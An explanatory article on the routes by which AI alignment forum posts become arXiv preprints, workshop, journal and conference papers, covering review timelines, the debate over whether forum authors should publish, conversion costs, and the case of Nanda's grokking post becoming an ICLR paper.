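# How alignment forum posts become workshop and conference papers

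## What routes lead from a forum post to a published paper?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. The field developed largely on the web, and much of its research still appears first as forum posts. A forum post here means research that is posted on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum without prior review and is open to public comment.

Some forum posts become papers, which may be preprints, short workshop papers, journal articles, or full papers at major conferences. These differ in who checks the work and how long that takes, and they carry very different weight with readers who have never heard of LessWrong.

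### LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

LessWrong is a discussion site that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, started in 2009. Its users write about human reasoning and, increasingly, about AI. The Alignment Forum is a narrower site for technical alignment research. The LessWrong team opened a trial version in July 2018 and fully launched it on 29 October 2018. It replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which started in about 2015, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *AI Alignment Forum*.

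The Alignment Forum and LessWrong run on the same code and database. Everything on the Alignment Forum appears automatically on LessWrong, but only some LessWrong posts appear on the Alignment Forum. *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), the Alignment Forum's guide for users, put the membership at 50 to 100 people, who could post without review and promote other people's LessWrong posts to the forum. Working on alignment for a living was not enough to join. Non-members could post on LessWrong and hope that a member or an administrator promoted the piece. From August 2021 they could also submit it directly to the Alignment Forum and get a decision within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation if it was rejected. Either way, the text went up on LessWrong at once, and administrators could watch the reaction there before deciding.

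The Alignment Forum's founders had considered a journal. In 2018 they thought a conference or journal might have been the right thing to build twenty years earlier, but that an online forum could now give the field much faster and more comprehensive peer review. According to the 2021 guide, the advantages they had in mind were immediate publication, ratings from many readers, and links that anyone could share. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, LessWrong's lead developer, Habryka (2018), also named easing newcomers into technical research as a core goal of the design.

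Forum feedback can be fast. A reader can find a hole in an argument an hour after it goes up, and the author can fix the text the same day. It is less clear that this feedback is more comprehensive than peer review. Nobody assigns readers to a forum post, so a well-known author may get several expert critics and an unknown author none. Readers' votes add up to a score called karma, but an outsider cannot tell from the score whether anyone checked a proof in the post.

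The forum's standard for posts is also deliberately loose. A thought is fit to post if a researcher would raise it with a colleague in the lab or at a research workshop. This suits half-finished ideas and conceptual work, meaning research that proceeds by argument, definition or theory, with few or no experiments. The team surveyed 34 early users, who most wanted to see posts of new theoretical research, slightly ahead of machine-learning research.

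### What counts as a publication

In peer review, other researchers in the field judge a manuscript before a venue decides whether to accept it. In machine learning, the process is usually double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers do not know each other's identities.

A preprint is a paper that its author makes public before peer review, or without it. Preprints in this field nearly always appear on arXiv, a free online archive whose volunteer moderators check whether a submission is suitable but do not referee it. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reported that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about double the number two years earlier, and announced a rate limit, which is now two papers a month for each submitter.

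A workshop paper is a short or early paper that gets a light review, and its author presents it at a one-day meeting attached to a conference. A main-conference paper gets a full review and appears in the conference proceedings. A journal article gets a comparable review but usually has no meeting attached and no yearly deadline. The most important journal here is Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), which opened in 2022 and publishes its reviews alongside its papers.

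Acceptance at an *archival* venue counts as formal publication, and other reviewed venues will then generally refuse the same work. Most workshops are *non-archival*, meaning that acceptance does not count as formal publication, so an author may present work there and still submit it elsewhere. For example, TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* prohibit any text, figures or results that the authors have published at another archival, peer-reviewed venue, but allow overlap with preprints and with workshops that publicly declare in writing that they are non-archival. An author who hopes to publish in TMLR should look for that declaration before submitting to a workshop.

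### Why conferences outrank journals

In machine learning, the papers that count most appear at three annual conferences: NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). In most sciences, a conference talk is a preview and the journal article is the finished product.

Researchers prefer conferences to journals in large part because conferences are faster. A conference has to decide by a fixed date, while a traditional journal may take a year or more, by which time a result about a particular model can be out of date. The rest of the reason is habit. Employers learned to count conference papers, so researchers sent their best work to conferences, which gave employers good reason to keep counting them. Even the journal TMLR equates its highest award with a best-paper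 award at a top conference in its guidelines.

Some organisers have begun to acknowledge problems with the conference system. RLJ's *The Reinforcement Learning Journal is now accepting submissions* (2026) describes two. Because all the papers arrive at once, organisers assign reviewers by availability, and not always by expertise. Because all the decisions go out together, a paper that needs more discussion may not get it. The associated Reinforcement Learning Conference has therefore dropped its single yearly deadline. Authors now submit to the journal throughout the year, and those with accepted papers present at the next conference.

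### The routes side by side

| Route | Who checks the work | Rough time to a result | What the author has at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | Readers, by votes and comments, after it appears | Immediate on LessWrong; up to three days for an Alignment Forum decision | A public page with a score and perhaps some criticism |
| arXiv preprint | Volunteer moderators, for suitability only | Usually days; longer if moderators hold it | A permanent, citable paper without peer review |
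| Workshop paper | A few reviewers, lightly | One to several weeks after the deadline | A poster or short talk; usually still free to submit elsewhere |
| TMLR article | An action editor and at least three reviewers | Two to three months, sometimes more | An archival journal article with public reviews |
| Main-conference paper | Several reviewers and a senior "area chair" | About four months after a yearly deadline | An archival paper, a presentation and the field's strongest credential |

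TMLR aims to reach a decision about nine weeks after submission, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, with longer waits for manuscripts over 12 pages. In *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?*, Robertson (2026) examined public records for 4,865 decided submissions and found a median of 45 days between the third review and the decision, compared with the 35 implied by the journal's guidance. If the journal assigns an editor within a week and the reviews arrive two weeks later, the median paper takes about nine and a half weeks. Late reviews lengthen the wait, so an author with a grant deadline would do better to plan on three months. Winter closures can add more time, since TMLR stopped taking new submissions from early December to early January in each of the last two winters.

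ICLR and TMLR, in the last two rows of the table, also have different review criteria. ICLR's reviewers judge whether a paper is correct and significant. TMLR's reviewers ask whether the evidence supports the claims and whether at least some of the journal's readers would want to know the findings. TMLR will accept a modest contribution that meets both criteria.

### Combining the routes

Authors often use several of these routes for one piece of work. Someone might post an argument on LessWrong in March, put a fuller version on arXiv in May, take a short version to a non-archival workshop in July and submit the full paper to TMLR in the autumn. None of these steps prevents the next. TMLR considers work that is already online, provided it is not in another venue's official proceedings, and asks its reviewers not to look for the authors' names, so people can still submit work they have posted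 on a forum under their own name.

Authors can also present a TMLR article at a main conference. In October 2025 the journal joined a shared track through which NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR invite journal authors to present their papers. To qualify at ICLR, an article must have one of three certifications that TMLR gives to selected papers, and it must not extend an earlier conference paper by the same authors. ICLR 2026 had 150 places for journal papers. Authors cannot publish the same results in both TMLR and a conference's proceedings.

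Researchers at universities and companies also commonly write the paper first and then post a summary or just a link on the forum to find readers, so anyone counting how many posts became papers has to check which came first. Other researchers never use the forum.

Another route is too new to have a track record. On 22 October 2026, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that a journal devoted to alignment was open for submissions. Alignment Journal pays its reviewers, with a bonus for early reports, and publishes a review summary with every paper. It accepts theorems, formal frameworks and conceptual arguments, if they are precise enough to be wrong. The Alignment Forum's founders passed over this sort of institution in 2018, but the journal borrows from forums by listing manuscripts under review on its home page, where readers can offer to review them.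 Nobody yet knows how much weight employers or funders will give to acceptance there.

### Who the independent researchers are

An independent researcher does research without a position at a university or AI company, usually on a grant or stipend. Some are between degrees or jobs. Some have finished MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors, and others prefer to work alone.

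A university researcher who writes a forum post has a well-known employer, colleagues who can vouch for the work, and a salary that does not depend on this one result. An independent researcher may have only the post. ICLR's organisers, explaining their submission rules for 2027, listed several purposes of peer review, including giving non-experts a sign of credibility when they cannot assess the research themselves and helping institutions decide who gets jobs, grants and computing power. It seems reasonable to infer that peer review helps most when a researcher has little other evidence of credibility. This inference is stronger for an applicant to a doctoral programme whose professors have never read LessWrong than it is inside the alignment community, where a funder may read the forum and already know the author's record.

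Independent researchers also face obstacles that employed researchers do not. TMLR and ICLR both handle submissions through OpenReview, a peer review website, and TMLR requires every author to have an active profile there. According to the *Submission instructions* for ALT, a learning theory conference, a new profile can spend up to two weeks in moderation if it has no institutional email address, but is activated automatically if it has one. An unaffiliated author who signs up in the week of a deadline may therefore miss it.

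Papers by people new to the conferences do worse in review as well. At ICLR 2026, about 20 percent of submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with a committee member among their authors. They attributed some of this to low-quality and AI-generated papers, but said many others in the group were excellent. The figures are only a rough guide to how independent researchers do, since the group includes many doctoral students and excludes independent researchers whose mentor is a co-author and sits on the committee. For 2027, ICLR allows each author only one submission on which nobody qualifies as a reviewer, so a newcomer without a qualified co-author can submit only one paper that year.

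## Should forum authors publish papers at all?

Alignment researchers have argued on the forums since at least 2022 about whether forum authors should publish papers. In August of that year Jan Brauner, an AI safety researcher, urged forum authors to put their best posts on arXiv. In 2023 David Krueger, a machine learning professor now at the University of Montreal, went further and suggested that funders should require publishable work. The main reply came from Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI and had by then worked on alignment full-time for two years without writing a peer-reviewed paper about it. David Manheim, who writes for both journals and forums, answered Byrnes.

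Most of the disagreement over whether forum authors should publish papers is factual. People disagree about whether outside experts miss forum posts, how much research writing a paper displaces, and whether forum authors unknowingly repeat older work and reviewers would notice. Someone could measure all of this, but so far there are mostly anecdotes and a few small counts.

### The case for publishing

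Brauner's main argument is that researchers are more likely to find work posted on arXiv. A preprint there shows up in Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, and in the newsletters and tools that machine learning researchers use to follow new papers. It can also collect citations, which attract readers who may cite it in turn. Brauner listed two smaller benefits: a preprint establishes who had an idea first, and other authors can cite it without making their own paper look less credible. He thought most LessWrong posts should stay on the forum, and his advice was most useful for work with an audience beyond it.

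Krueger was more concerned with the people who never see the work. He recounted conversations with alignment researchers outside universities, and Transformer's late-2025 magazine article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* repeated their reasons for not publishing: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy. Krueger answered that authors cannot know in advance which strangers have useful expertise, and that a stranger who never sees the work cannot contribute to it. If the remaining obstacle was that nobody wanted to do the writing, funders could make grants conditional on "legible" output, meaning work that outsiders can read and judge.

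Esben Kran, a co-founder of the research organisation Apart Research, made a shorter version of this argument in March 2025. Kajus (2025) had asked, *What is the theory of change behind writing papers about AI safety?* Kran replied that papers make sense because tens of thousands of career machine learning researchers could help.

### Do outside researchers miss forum posts?

Some people who summarize research leave out forum posts on purpose. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the field, covered only peer-reviewed research and acknowledged that this excluded LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. A former research consultant, replying to Brauner, reported almost always ignoring anything not listed in Google Scholar or a similar index when preparing evidence summaries for companies and governments.

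However, the same review also left out arXiv preprints, so an author who had followed Brauner's advice would still have needed a peer-reviewed paper to be included.

Academic papers do cite forum posts, though not always properly. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) cites a 2022 Alignment Forum post but lists the author as "Alignment Forum". The researchers did not need arXiv to find the post, but its writer gets no credit by name. This single reference illustrates Brauner's worry about credit but doesn't show how common the problem is.

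Only a few forum posts have reached specialists without a conference. In 2020 a pseudonymous LessWrong author, nostalgebraist, described the "logit lens", a way to see which word a language model would predict if it stopped partway through its computation. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of research into how language models work internally, cites the post alongside academic papers and describes the method as widely used.

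Manheim described three pieces of work that began on the forums and that he later put on arXiv. The first, about the ways a measure can fail once people optimise for it, grew out of a post by Scott Garrabrant. It received seven citations in its first year and about 50 more by August 2022. The other two had been up since 2021, and Google had not yet recorded a citation for either. The figures suggest that moving to arXiv can bring a large academic audience but often does not, though nobody knows how many citations the original posts would have received without the arXiv versions.

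Sceptics also point out that hardly anyone reads most academic papers. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a related site, guessed that a careful forum post gets about ten times as many readers as a paper that took the same effort. That may well be true, but it does not answer Krueger's argument, which depends on who the readers are. A post can reach a thousand forum readers and still miss the one statistician who would have spotted the error.

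### Does staying off arXiv protect authors from competition?

Krueger also suggested, more cynically, that not publishing creates a "moat" around an author's research. Anyone who wants to work on the topic has to talk to the author, who becomes a gatekeeper. More skilled researchers are also less likely to criticise the work and make it obsolete.

Several commenters rejected this. One observed that anyone can follow a link to the Alignment Forum and read the research, while many journals charge for access. Another thought that forum authors were more exposed, because an academic could take an idea from LessWrong and get the recognition for it. The second commenter suggested simpler reasons why people do not publish: either they have correctly judged that papers are not worth the trouble, or they exaggerate the trouble because academic writing is boring and frustrating.

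Krueger replied that he was not accusing anyone of trying to build a moat. He argued that these authors face less competition, whatever their motives, and that more competition would push them to write more clearly. This argument is easier to test than a claim about subconscious motives, but it adds little to the case for publishing. A public post protects its author from competition only if capable outsiders do not read it, so the moat argument depends on the claim about visibility.

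### What does a paper displace?

Byrnes did not dispute that some people should write papers. His objection was that writing one takes time away from research, and that Krueger seemed to assume almost everyone was misjudging this trade-off in the same direction. To explain, he gave letters to the things a researcher might spend time on:

- **A:** actual progress
- **B:** legible signs of progress
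- **C:** figuring things out
- **D:** explaining those things to people who work on existential risk, meaning the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe
- **E:** explaining them to the machine learning community

Byrnes used the first two to argue about incentives. Researchers get grants, jobs and status from B, so if anything they will do too little of A. The other three were his attempt to reconstruct Krueger's view, in which someone whose money and status come entirely from the existential-risk community has no reason to do E. Byrnes agreed that E was worth doing, but leaned towards thinking the field was already doing slightly too much of it. He expected university researchers such as Krueger to keep doing E because their jobs require it, and good ideas to reach machine learning through them. He also thought that for some people and projects, getting results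 into a conference could cut C and D by half or more, and that the loss could be much larger when the prospect of a paper changed what someone chose to study.

The halving is a guess, and Byrnes applied it only to some people. It must also depend on the project's size. Manheim estimated that one conversion took about 100 hours, which is more than half of a month's full-time work but only about a twentieth of a year's.

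The concern about topics has more support, including from people who want more peer review. Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Journal: Features and policies*, complained that machine learning conferences overemphasise short-term capabilities at the expense of long-term conceptual understanding. Their new journal is partly a response to this. MacKinlay and Riedel (2026), in *An Alignment Journal: Coming soon*, gave priority to work that would benefit from a more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets but doesn't suit a conference. When a reader asked whether the journal would take very speculative philosophy, one of the organisers replied that even a slight perception of softness could hurt a new journal in a technical field. Some conceptual work will therefore have trouble finding a reviewed venue anywhere. Finding out whether authors change their topics as a result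 would require evidence about what they write.

One reader who replied to the article in Transformer defended working in a closed group more bluntly, arguing that all fast-moving fields are insular and that outside interference would stop their progress. The reader gave Einstein and von Neumann as examples of what academia no longer produces, though both published in ordinary journals.

### Can blog posts and emails do the same job?

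Byrnes thought a blog post without alignment jargon was about as likely to reach machine learning researchers as a conference paper, and took far less time. He had tried a similar approach in neuroscience, writing posts that assumed a neuroscientist's background, sending them to the scientists whose work they discussed, and emailing other scientists with questions about their papers. He was confident that far more neuroscientists knew his ideas than would have if he had spent the same time on peer-reviewed papers. Some of the scientists he contacted said he might be the first person to read their paper in detail, apart from close collaborators and referees.

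Manheim answered that Byrnes was unusually proactive and had a doctorate. Most people would find this approach harder than publishing, and someone early in their career may not be taken seriously without a record that strangers can check. This seems right for most independent researchers. An email from an unknown person with no publications is easy to ignore, and Byrnes's experience is weak evidence of how often such emails get an answer.

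### Publication as a public good

Manheim also thought Byrnes was doing the wrong calculation. When a researcher publishes, most of the benefit goes to other people, so publication is a public good. Economists expect individuals to supply too little of a public good, because each contributor bears the whole burden but receives only a small part of the benefit.

Suppose an author loses *c* by writing a paper and gains *b*, while everyone else gains *B*. A self-interested author publishes only if *b* is greater than *c*, but there is a gain overall if *b* + *B* is greater than *c*. When *c* is between *b* and *b* + *B*, the author will sensibly decide not to publish, and the field will be worse off. This is the best justification for Krueger's proposal, since a funder can pay authors for work that mainly helps others.

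But research is a public good too. If the author would otherwise have spent the time on research that benefits other people by *R*, publishing is better for the field only if *b* + *B* is greater than *c* + *R*. Manheim's argument shows that authors should consider more than their own costs and benefits, but not that they publish too little, because Byrnes's point was that *R* is sometimes very large.

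The disagreement is then about the sizes of *B* and *R*, which vary from project to project. For a finished experiment with a clear result, *R* may be only a few weeks of work and *B* could be substantial. For a half-formed theory that only a dozen people can follow, *R* may be large and *B* small. A rule that every grant must produce a paper treats both cases the same, which is a good reason for funders to decide project by project.

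Another commenter asked why Krueger's rule would help, and what difference a dozen more people would make when thousands of academics already need papers to keep their funding. The reply was that nobody funds those academics to produce the right kind of work.

### Do forum authors repeat older work?

Manheim warned that researchers can easily convince themselves they are making progress when they are duplicating work they have never read, which peer reviewers would quickly point out. The best evidence for this comes from *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside AI models.

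According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were publishing analyses of the insides of language models by 2016. They had a popular workshop from 2018, and in 2020 their field's main conference gave the subject its own track. A separate movement, *mechanistic interpretability*, began with image models. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the name in a series of online articles that started in 2020. This group turned to language models in 2021 without engaging the NLP researchers already studying them. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that newer research often reinvents the older methods and repeats the same debates, for example about whether a correlation inside a model explains its behaviour. Popular tutorials contribute to this because their reading lists start in 2021 or 2022.

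*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, connects the field's separation from other interpretability research to where its researchers published. Most of the early work appeared on blogs and forums such as LessWrong. When the two groups met, NLP researchers accused the newcomers of rediscovering established methods. The newcomers replied that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave.

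The duplication that worried Manheim did happen, at least in one important area. But even Saphra and Wiegreffe, who are critical, say that some of the new findings went beyond earlier work and excited NLP researchers. Many of the leading authors worked at AI companies rather than independently, so a lack of academic jobs does not explain the split.

Peer review may not have prevented the duplication. Saphra had earlier found that more than three times as many ICML 2020 papers cited the leading computer vision conference as cited any of the main NLP conferences. Reviewers from the same community might not have known the older work either. An author who submitted to the NLP workshop would have been much more likely to hear about it. For avoiding duplication, the choice of reviewers matters more than whether the result counts as a paper.

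### Are forum comments better than peer review?

Some forum users think the forums already have the better system. A former neuroscientist who had moved to publishing on LessWrong argued that experts discuss journal articles in private, while forum readers discuss posts in public, where everyone can learn from the exchange. Peer review is also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in the rest of the world. The same article describes overworked reviewers handing their reviews to ChatGPT, which led ICML to expand its ethics policy.

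Riedel and colleagues accept much of this criticism, and describe conference reviewers as rushed and weakly motivated. But they say that on forums, often only the most popular work gets deep expert review. They consider about $3,000 per paper a reasonable amount to spend on reviewers, and estimate that a typical research paper in the United States costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

Nobody seems to have compared the two systems directly, for instance by counting the errors that each one finds in the same work. Some evidence suggests that papers in this field get less checking than their format implies. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim. With so few papers in the sample, the true share that cite such a check could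 be as high as 28 percent, and only one person coded the papers. New papers can also rarely cite replications of themselves, so the result partly reflects timing. Still, a result's appearance in a paper doesn't mean that someone has independently tested it.

### arXiv without peer review

Byrnes and Manheim came closest to agreeing on preprints. Byrnes said that people who want the style and citability of an academic paper can get both from arXiv much faster than through peer review, and that this is sometimes a great choice. Manheim "unambiguously" endorsed starting with a preprint. A preprint alone brings no feedback from reviewers, but an author can also submit it to a journal and decide after seeing the reviews whether to continue. The Alignment Journal's statement of scope now requires each submission to be on arXiv or another approved preprint server, except for types of paper that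 the servers do not accept.

This compromise works only if arXiv accepts the paper, and its moderators have rejected some converted forum posts. It also doesn't address duplication unless the right specialist happens to read the preprint and gets in touch.

AI companies can also release research on their own informal blogs. One reader of the Transformer article welcomed the alignment blogs that Anthropic and OpenAI run because they take less effort than formal publication. An independent researcher can start a blog too, but it won't carry a well-known company's name. For someone whose work alignment researchers already read, a preprint provides most of the benefits Brauner promised, for fairly little effort. A newcomer also gets a searchable, citable paper, but still has no reviewer's judgement to show a university or employer.

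## What work does it take to turn a post into a paper?

Converting a forum post into a manuscript that a preprint server or reviewed venue will accept can involve anything from changing the file format to running a new set of experiments. When Brauner urged forum authors to use arXiv in 2022, he thought conversion was sometimes as easy as making a PDF, and that submission would then take less than an hour. Some people replied with logged or estimated times for their own conversions, two of which had taken about 100 hours or more.

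Neel Nanda's *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025) describes how to do this work for machine learning research. Nanda studies mechanistic interpretability and had supervised more than 20 papers when he wrote it. His advice assumes that the evidence comes from experiments, so people writing conceptual papers will find the parts about claims and earlier research more useful than the rest.

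### Narrowing the claims

A forum post can include every result, hunch and loose end from a project, but Nanda thinks a paper should argue for one to three specific claims that fit together, because readers will remember only a few sentences. He suggests that authors list what they have learned, show the list to someone else, and ask themselves how comfortable they would be defending each item. Anything that doesn't support the chosen claims goes into an appendix or gets cut.

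The author also has to decide how strong each claim should be. One trustworthy example is enough to show that something can happen inside a language model, but a claim that it usually happens needs evidence from many settings. Stronger claims make more interesting papers, which tempts authors to claim more than their evidence supports.

Narrowing a post improves the research when it exposes a gap. Nanda says he has often understood an idea properly only after writing it up. Narrowing can also remove useful material, such as an author's sense of what to try next. Nanda likes to see such material in an appendix or an accompanying blog post, and the original forum post can serve as the blog post.

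### Comparing the work with earlier research

The next job is to find out what others have already done and to explain in the introduction what is new. This can lead to more experiments. Nanda gives the example of a paper he worked on, which found that a single direction in a language model's internal activity controls whether it refuses a request. Researchers already knew that single directions could represent concepts, and some had looked for a refusal direction, with less convincing results. So Nanda and his co-authors had to show that their effects were larger and held in more models.

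Manheim put a paper about "dynamic safety envelopes" on arXiv without realising that alignment researcher Paul Christiano and others had already superseded it. He later called the paper poorly researched and thought it should not have gone on arXiv. He had never posted it on the forum, where a reader might have told him about their work.

Not all of the work on citations improves a paper. Nanda complains that authors have to cite the first appearance of an idea even when a later version is clearer, and that people can take offence if a paper leaves them out. He also thinks reviewers care too much about novelty and undervalue careful replications. A long list of loosely related citations mostly shows that the author knows the customs. An honest comparison with earlier work is more useful because it shows readers how much they have learned from the paper.

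### Testing the claims

Forum authors can post a promising result and ask for feedback, but reviewers will expect more evidence, usually including baselines and ablations. A *baseline* is an existing or simpler method that the author tests alongside the new one. An *ablation* removes or disables one part of a method or network to see what changes. If an author makes three changes to a standard method and only tests them together, nobody can tell which ones helped.

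Authors also need to check whether a result replicates. For a small network, this can be as simple as retraining it from several random starting points and reporting how much the results vary. For statistical tests, Nanda recommends much stricter thresholds than the usual *p* < 0.05, where *p* is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. He cites a study of 103 replication attempts in psychology, in which 74 percent of findings with *p* at or below 0.005 replicated, compared with 28 percent of those between 0.005 and 0.05. The rates may differ in machine learning, but exploratory projects in both fields give researchers many chances to find a pattern by luck.

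Nanda also advises authors to repeat their most important experiments using a different method, and to record which results they predicted and which they explained afterwards. Even a successful prediction can support the wrong explanation. In an earlier project, he worked out which algorithm a network should be using before he had the main evidence, which then seemed to confirm it. Other researchers later found that a different explanation was correct.

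Testing is the part of turning a post into a paper that is most likely to change an author's mind. It can also take the most work, since a failed check may mean starting the project over.

### Restructuring and formatting

Most people who open a paper read the abstract, but few read the whole paper. So Nanda recommends spending about equal time on the abstract, the introduction, the figures, and everything else combined. He tells the people he supervises to switch from research to writing about a month before a conference deadline, if they can. That leaves time for several drafts and feedback on each.

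Restructuring can make an argument easier to check, especially if the author adds enough detail for others to repeat the experiments. Formatting mainly affects whether moderators and reviewers take the paper seriously. Machine learning researchers write in LaTeX, a typesetting system that produces the standard look of a conference paper. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, told forum authors that they would probably need this look to get their papers onto arXiv without complications. He doubted that converting posts automatically would be good enough. A LessWrong developer had nearly finished a tool for exporting posts as academic-looking PDFs but shelved it.

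After turning one of his own posts into a paper, Manheim similarly found some of the effort useful and some wasted. He thought the extra writing, figures and citations had improved the work, but he saw no improvement from switching to a more scholarly style or from struggling with LaTeX's margins and TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams in LaTeX.

### What conversions cost in 2022

The best available figures come from the replies to Brauner.

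| Work | Effort before conversion | Cost of conversion | What the conversion involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper on Goodhart's law | Well under 300 hours on the post; about 50 on comments and discussion | About 100 hours, shared by several people | Extending the argument, LaTeX, diagrams, editing |
| Paper on the case for agent foundations | Perhaps under 20 hours writing the post, not counting most of the reading and thinking | 89 logged hours, plus an estimated 20 to 60 from a co-author | More writing, figures, citations, LaTeX, a change of style |
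| Report on the MTAIR project | Over 1,000 hours, probably closer to 3,000 | A few dozen hours and a couple of thousand dollars | Editing a series of posts into one document |
| Nanda's grokking post | Not recorded | About $200 for the first LaTeX version | Formatting only |

Goodhart's law is the problem of measures that fail once people optimise for them. Manheim disagreed with parts of Garrabrant's original post, and some of the 100 hours went on extending it to cover those disagreements, so the work included new research as well as formatting.

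The second paper explained why some people work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner would behave. Issa Rice wrote the original post and logged 89 hours on the conversion. Manheim, the co-author, had guessed that the total was about 100 hours. After seeing Rice's log, he estimated his own time at 20 to 60 hours and put the total closer to 150, which surprised him. Even the lowest total, 109 hours, is more than five times what Rice remembered spending on the post. Manheim's figure for the Goodhart conversion, which was from memory, may be too low by a similar amount.

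MTAIR, or Modeling Transformative AI Risks, mapped the arguments about how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. Turning its posts into a paper added only a few dozen hours to a project of 1,000 to 3,000 hours, because the team had already done the research and written it up. Manheim's group paid for editing, left the diagrams as screenshots and did not use LaTeX.

These are a few self-reports from 2022, and only Rice's comes from a log. Manheim worked on all three conversions reported in hours, and none of those required new machine learning experiments. The figures also leave out time spent answering reviewers. They show that conversion can take weeks of full-time work, but they aren't enough to estimate an average.

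One commenter with 28 papers on arXiv said that uploading the finished file usually took less than 15 minutes. Hendrycks suggested that a post probably shouldn't go on arXiv if its content took less than 300 hours to create. Manheim pointed out that the Goodhart post had taken much less than that, though it drew on a lot of earlier thinking.

### An example: Nanda's post on grokking

In *grokking*, a neural network memorises its training data and then, much later, suddenly starts getting unseen examples right. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, August 2022) explained how this happened in one small network. Nanda had recently left Anthropic and was doing independent research. The forum post had an estimated reading time of 43 minutes and came with a notebook of code.

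The network was a small transformer, the kind behind modern language models. It had to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Nanda trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those pairs but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 percent.

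Nanda worked out from the network's weights that it was treating numbers as positions on a circle and adding them by rotation. Let *a* and *b* be the two inputs, and let *w* = 2π*k*/113, where the whole number *k* sets the frequency of the rotation. The network computes the sine and cosine of *wa* and *wb*, and combines them using a standard identity:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

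The network then gives each possible answer *c* a score that depends on cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is correct. One frequency is not enough, because at frequency *k* = 14 an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer's 1. At *k* = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores puts it far below the correct answer. The network used five *key frequencies*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

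Nanda printed the post to a PDF and submitted it to arXiv, where moderators rejected it as a "blog post". They then rejected a LaTeX version without giving a reason. Nanda put the work aside for a few weeks and took the experience as evidence that arXiv was not an easy option.

By January 2023 a much-revised version was on arXiv as *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). Nanda and colleagues presented it orally at ICLR that year, and the conference labelled it a "top 25%" paper. The new version had more experiments, two co-authors from the University of California, Berkeley, and conference formatting, so it is hard to tell what changed the outcome at arXiv.

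### What the grokking paper added

The post already contained the main discovery. Nanda had found the algorithm and the five key frequencies, and had shown that the algorithm developed gradually before the network's sudden improvement. Some numbers are the same in the post and the paper. For example, both report that a simple sum of the predicted cosines accounts for 95 percent of the variation in the network's scores.

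The main claim changed, however. In the post, Nanda's main claim was that grokking is closely related to *phase changes*, sudden improvements in a network's ability during training. He speculated that they occur whenever several parts of a network have to work together, and that larger models go through many of them. In the paper, Nanda and colleagues argued that researchers can find *progress measures* by working out how a network does its task. A progress measure changes smoothly and starts to move before a sudden change in behaviour. Boaz Barak and colleagues had introduced progress measures earlier in 2022, relying mostly on theory. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the Berkeley co-authors, suggested using them to frame the grokking results, and the speculation about phase changes moved to an appendix.

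The paper's two main measures start with the scores that the network gives to each possible answer. A Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, turns these into a sum:

scores = constant + waves at the key frequencies + all other waves

The waves at the key frequencies are the ones that the addition algorithm uses. *Loss* is a number for how wrong the network's answers are, so lower is better. The definitions are then:

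- **Restricted loss** is the loss when the network keeps only the constant and the waves at the key frequencies.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training data when the network loses the waves at the key frequencies and keeps everything else.

Restricted loss measures how well the addition algorithm works by itself, and excluded loss measures how well the network does without it. A memorised solution should be spread over many waves, so removing a few waves will barely affect it, while a network that relies on the algorithm will do much worse.

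For roughly the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training pairs. From then until about pass 9,400, ordinary loss hardly changed on either the training pairs or the unseen ones. But excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the network was already starting to rely on the algorithm. Its performance on unseen pairs suddenly improved only after that, while it was discarding what it had memorised.

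The post had earlier versions of both measures. Nanda had called restricted loss "trig loss", and his excluded loss removed one frequency at a time, while the paper removed all five together. Lawrence Chan, the other Berkeley co-author, added a measure of how far the network's weights had concentrated on a few frequencies. The paper also merged the post's overlapping stages of training into three main phases with clear boundaries. The new names and boundaries make the paper easier to follow, but the original measures already supported the same conclusion.

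The new experiments did more for the research. In the post, Nanda had admitted that he had not checked other networks exhaustively and had studied only one form of *regularisation*, a constraint that discourages a network from simply memorising. He listed both as topics for future work. The paper took them up:

- **Other starting points:** Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, learned the same kind of algorithm with different key frequencies. Removing those frequencies raised the loss from about 0.0000002 to between 6.5 and 11, when random guessing would give about 4.7. Removing all the other frequencies made the networks slightly better.
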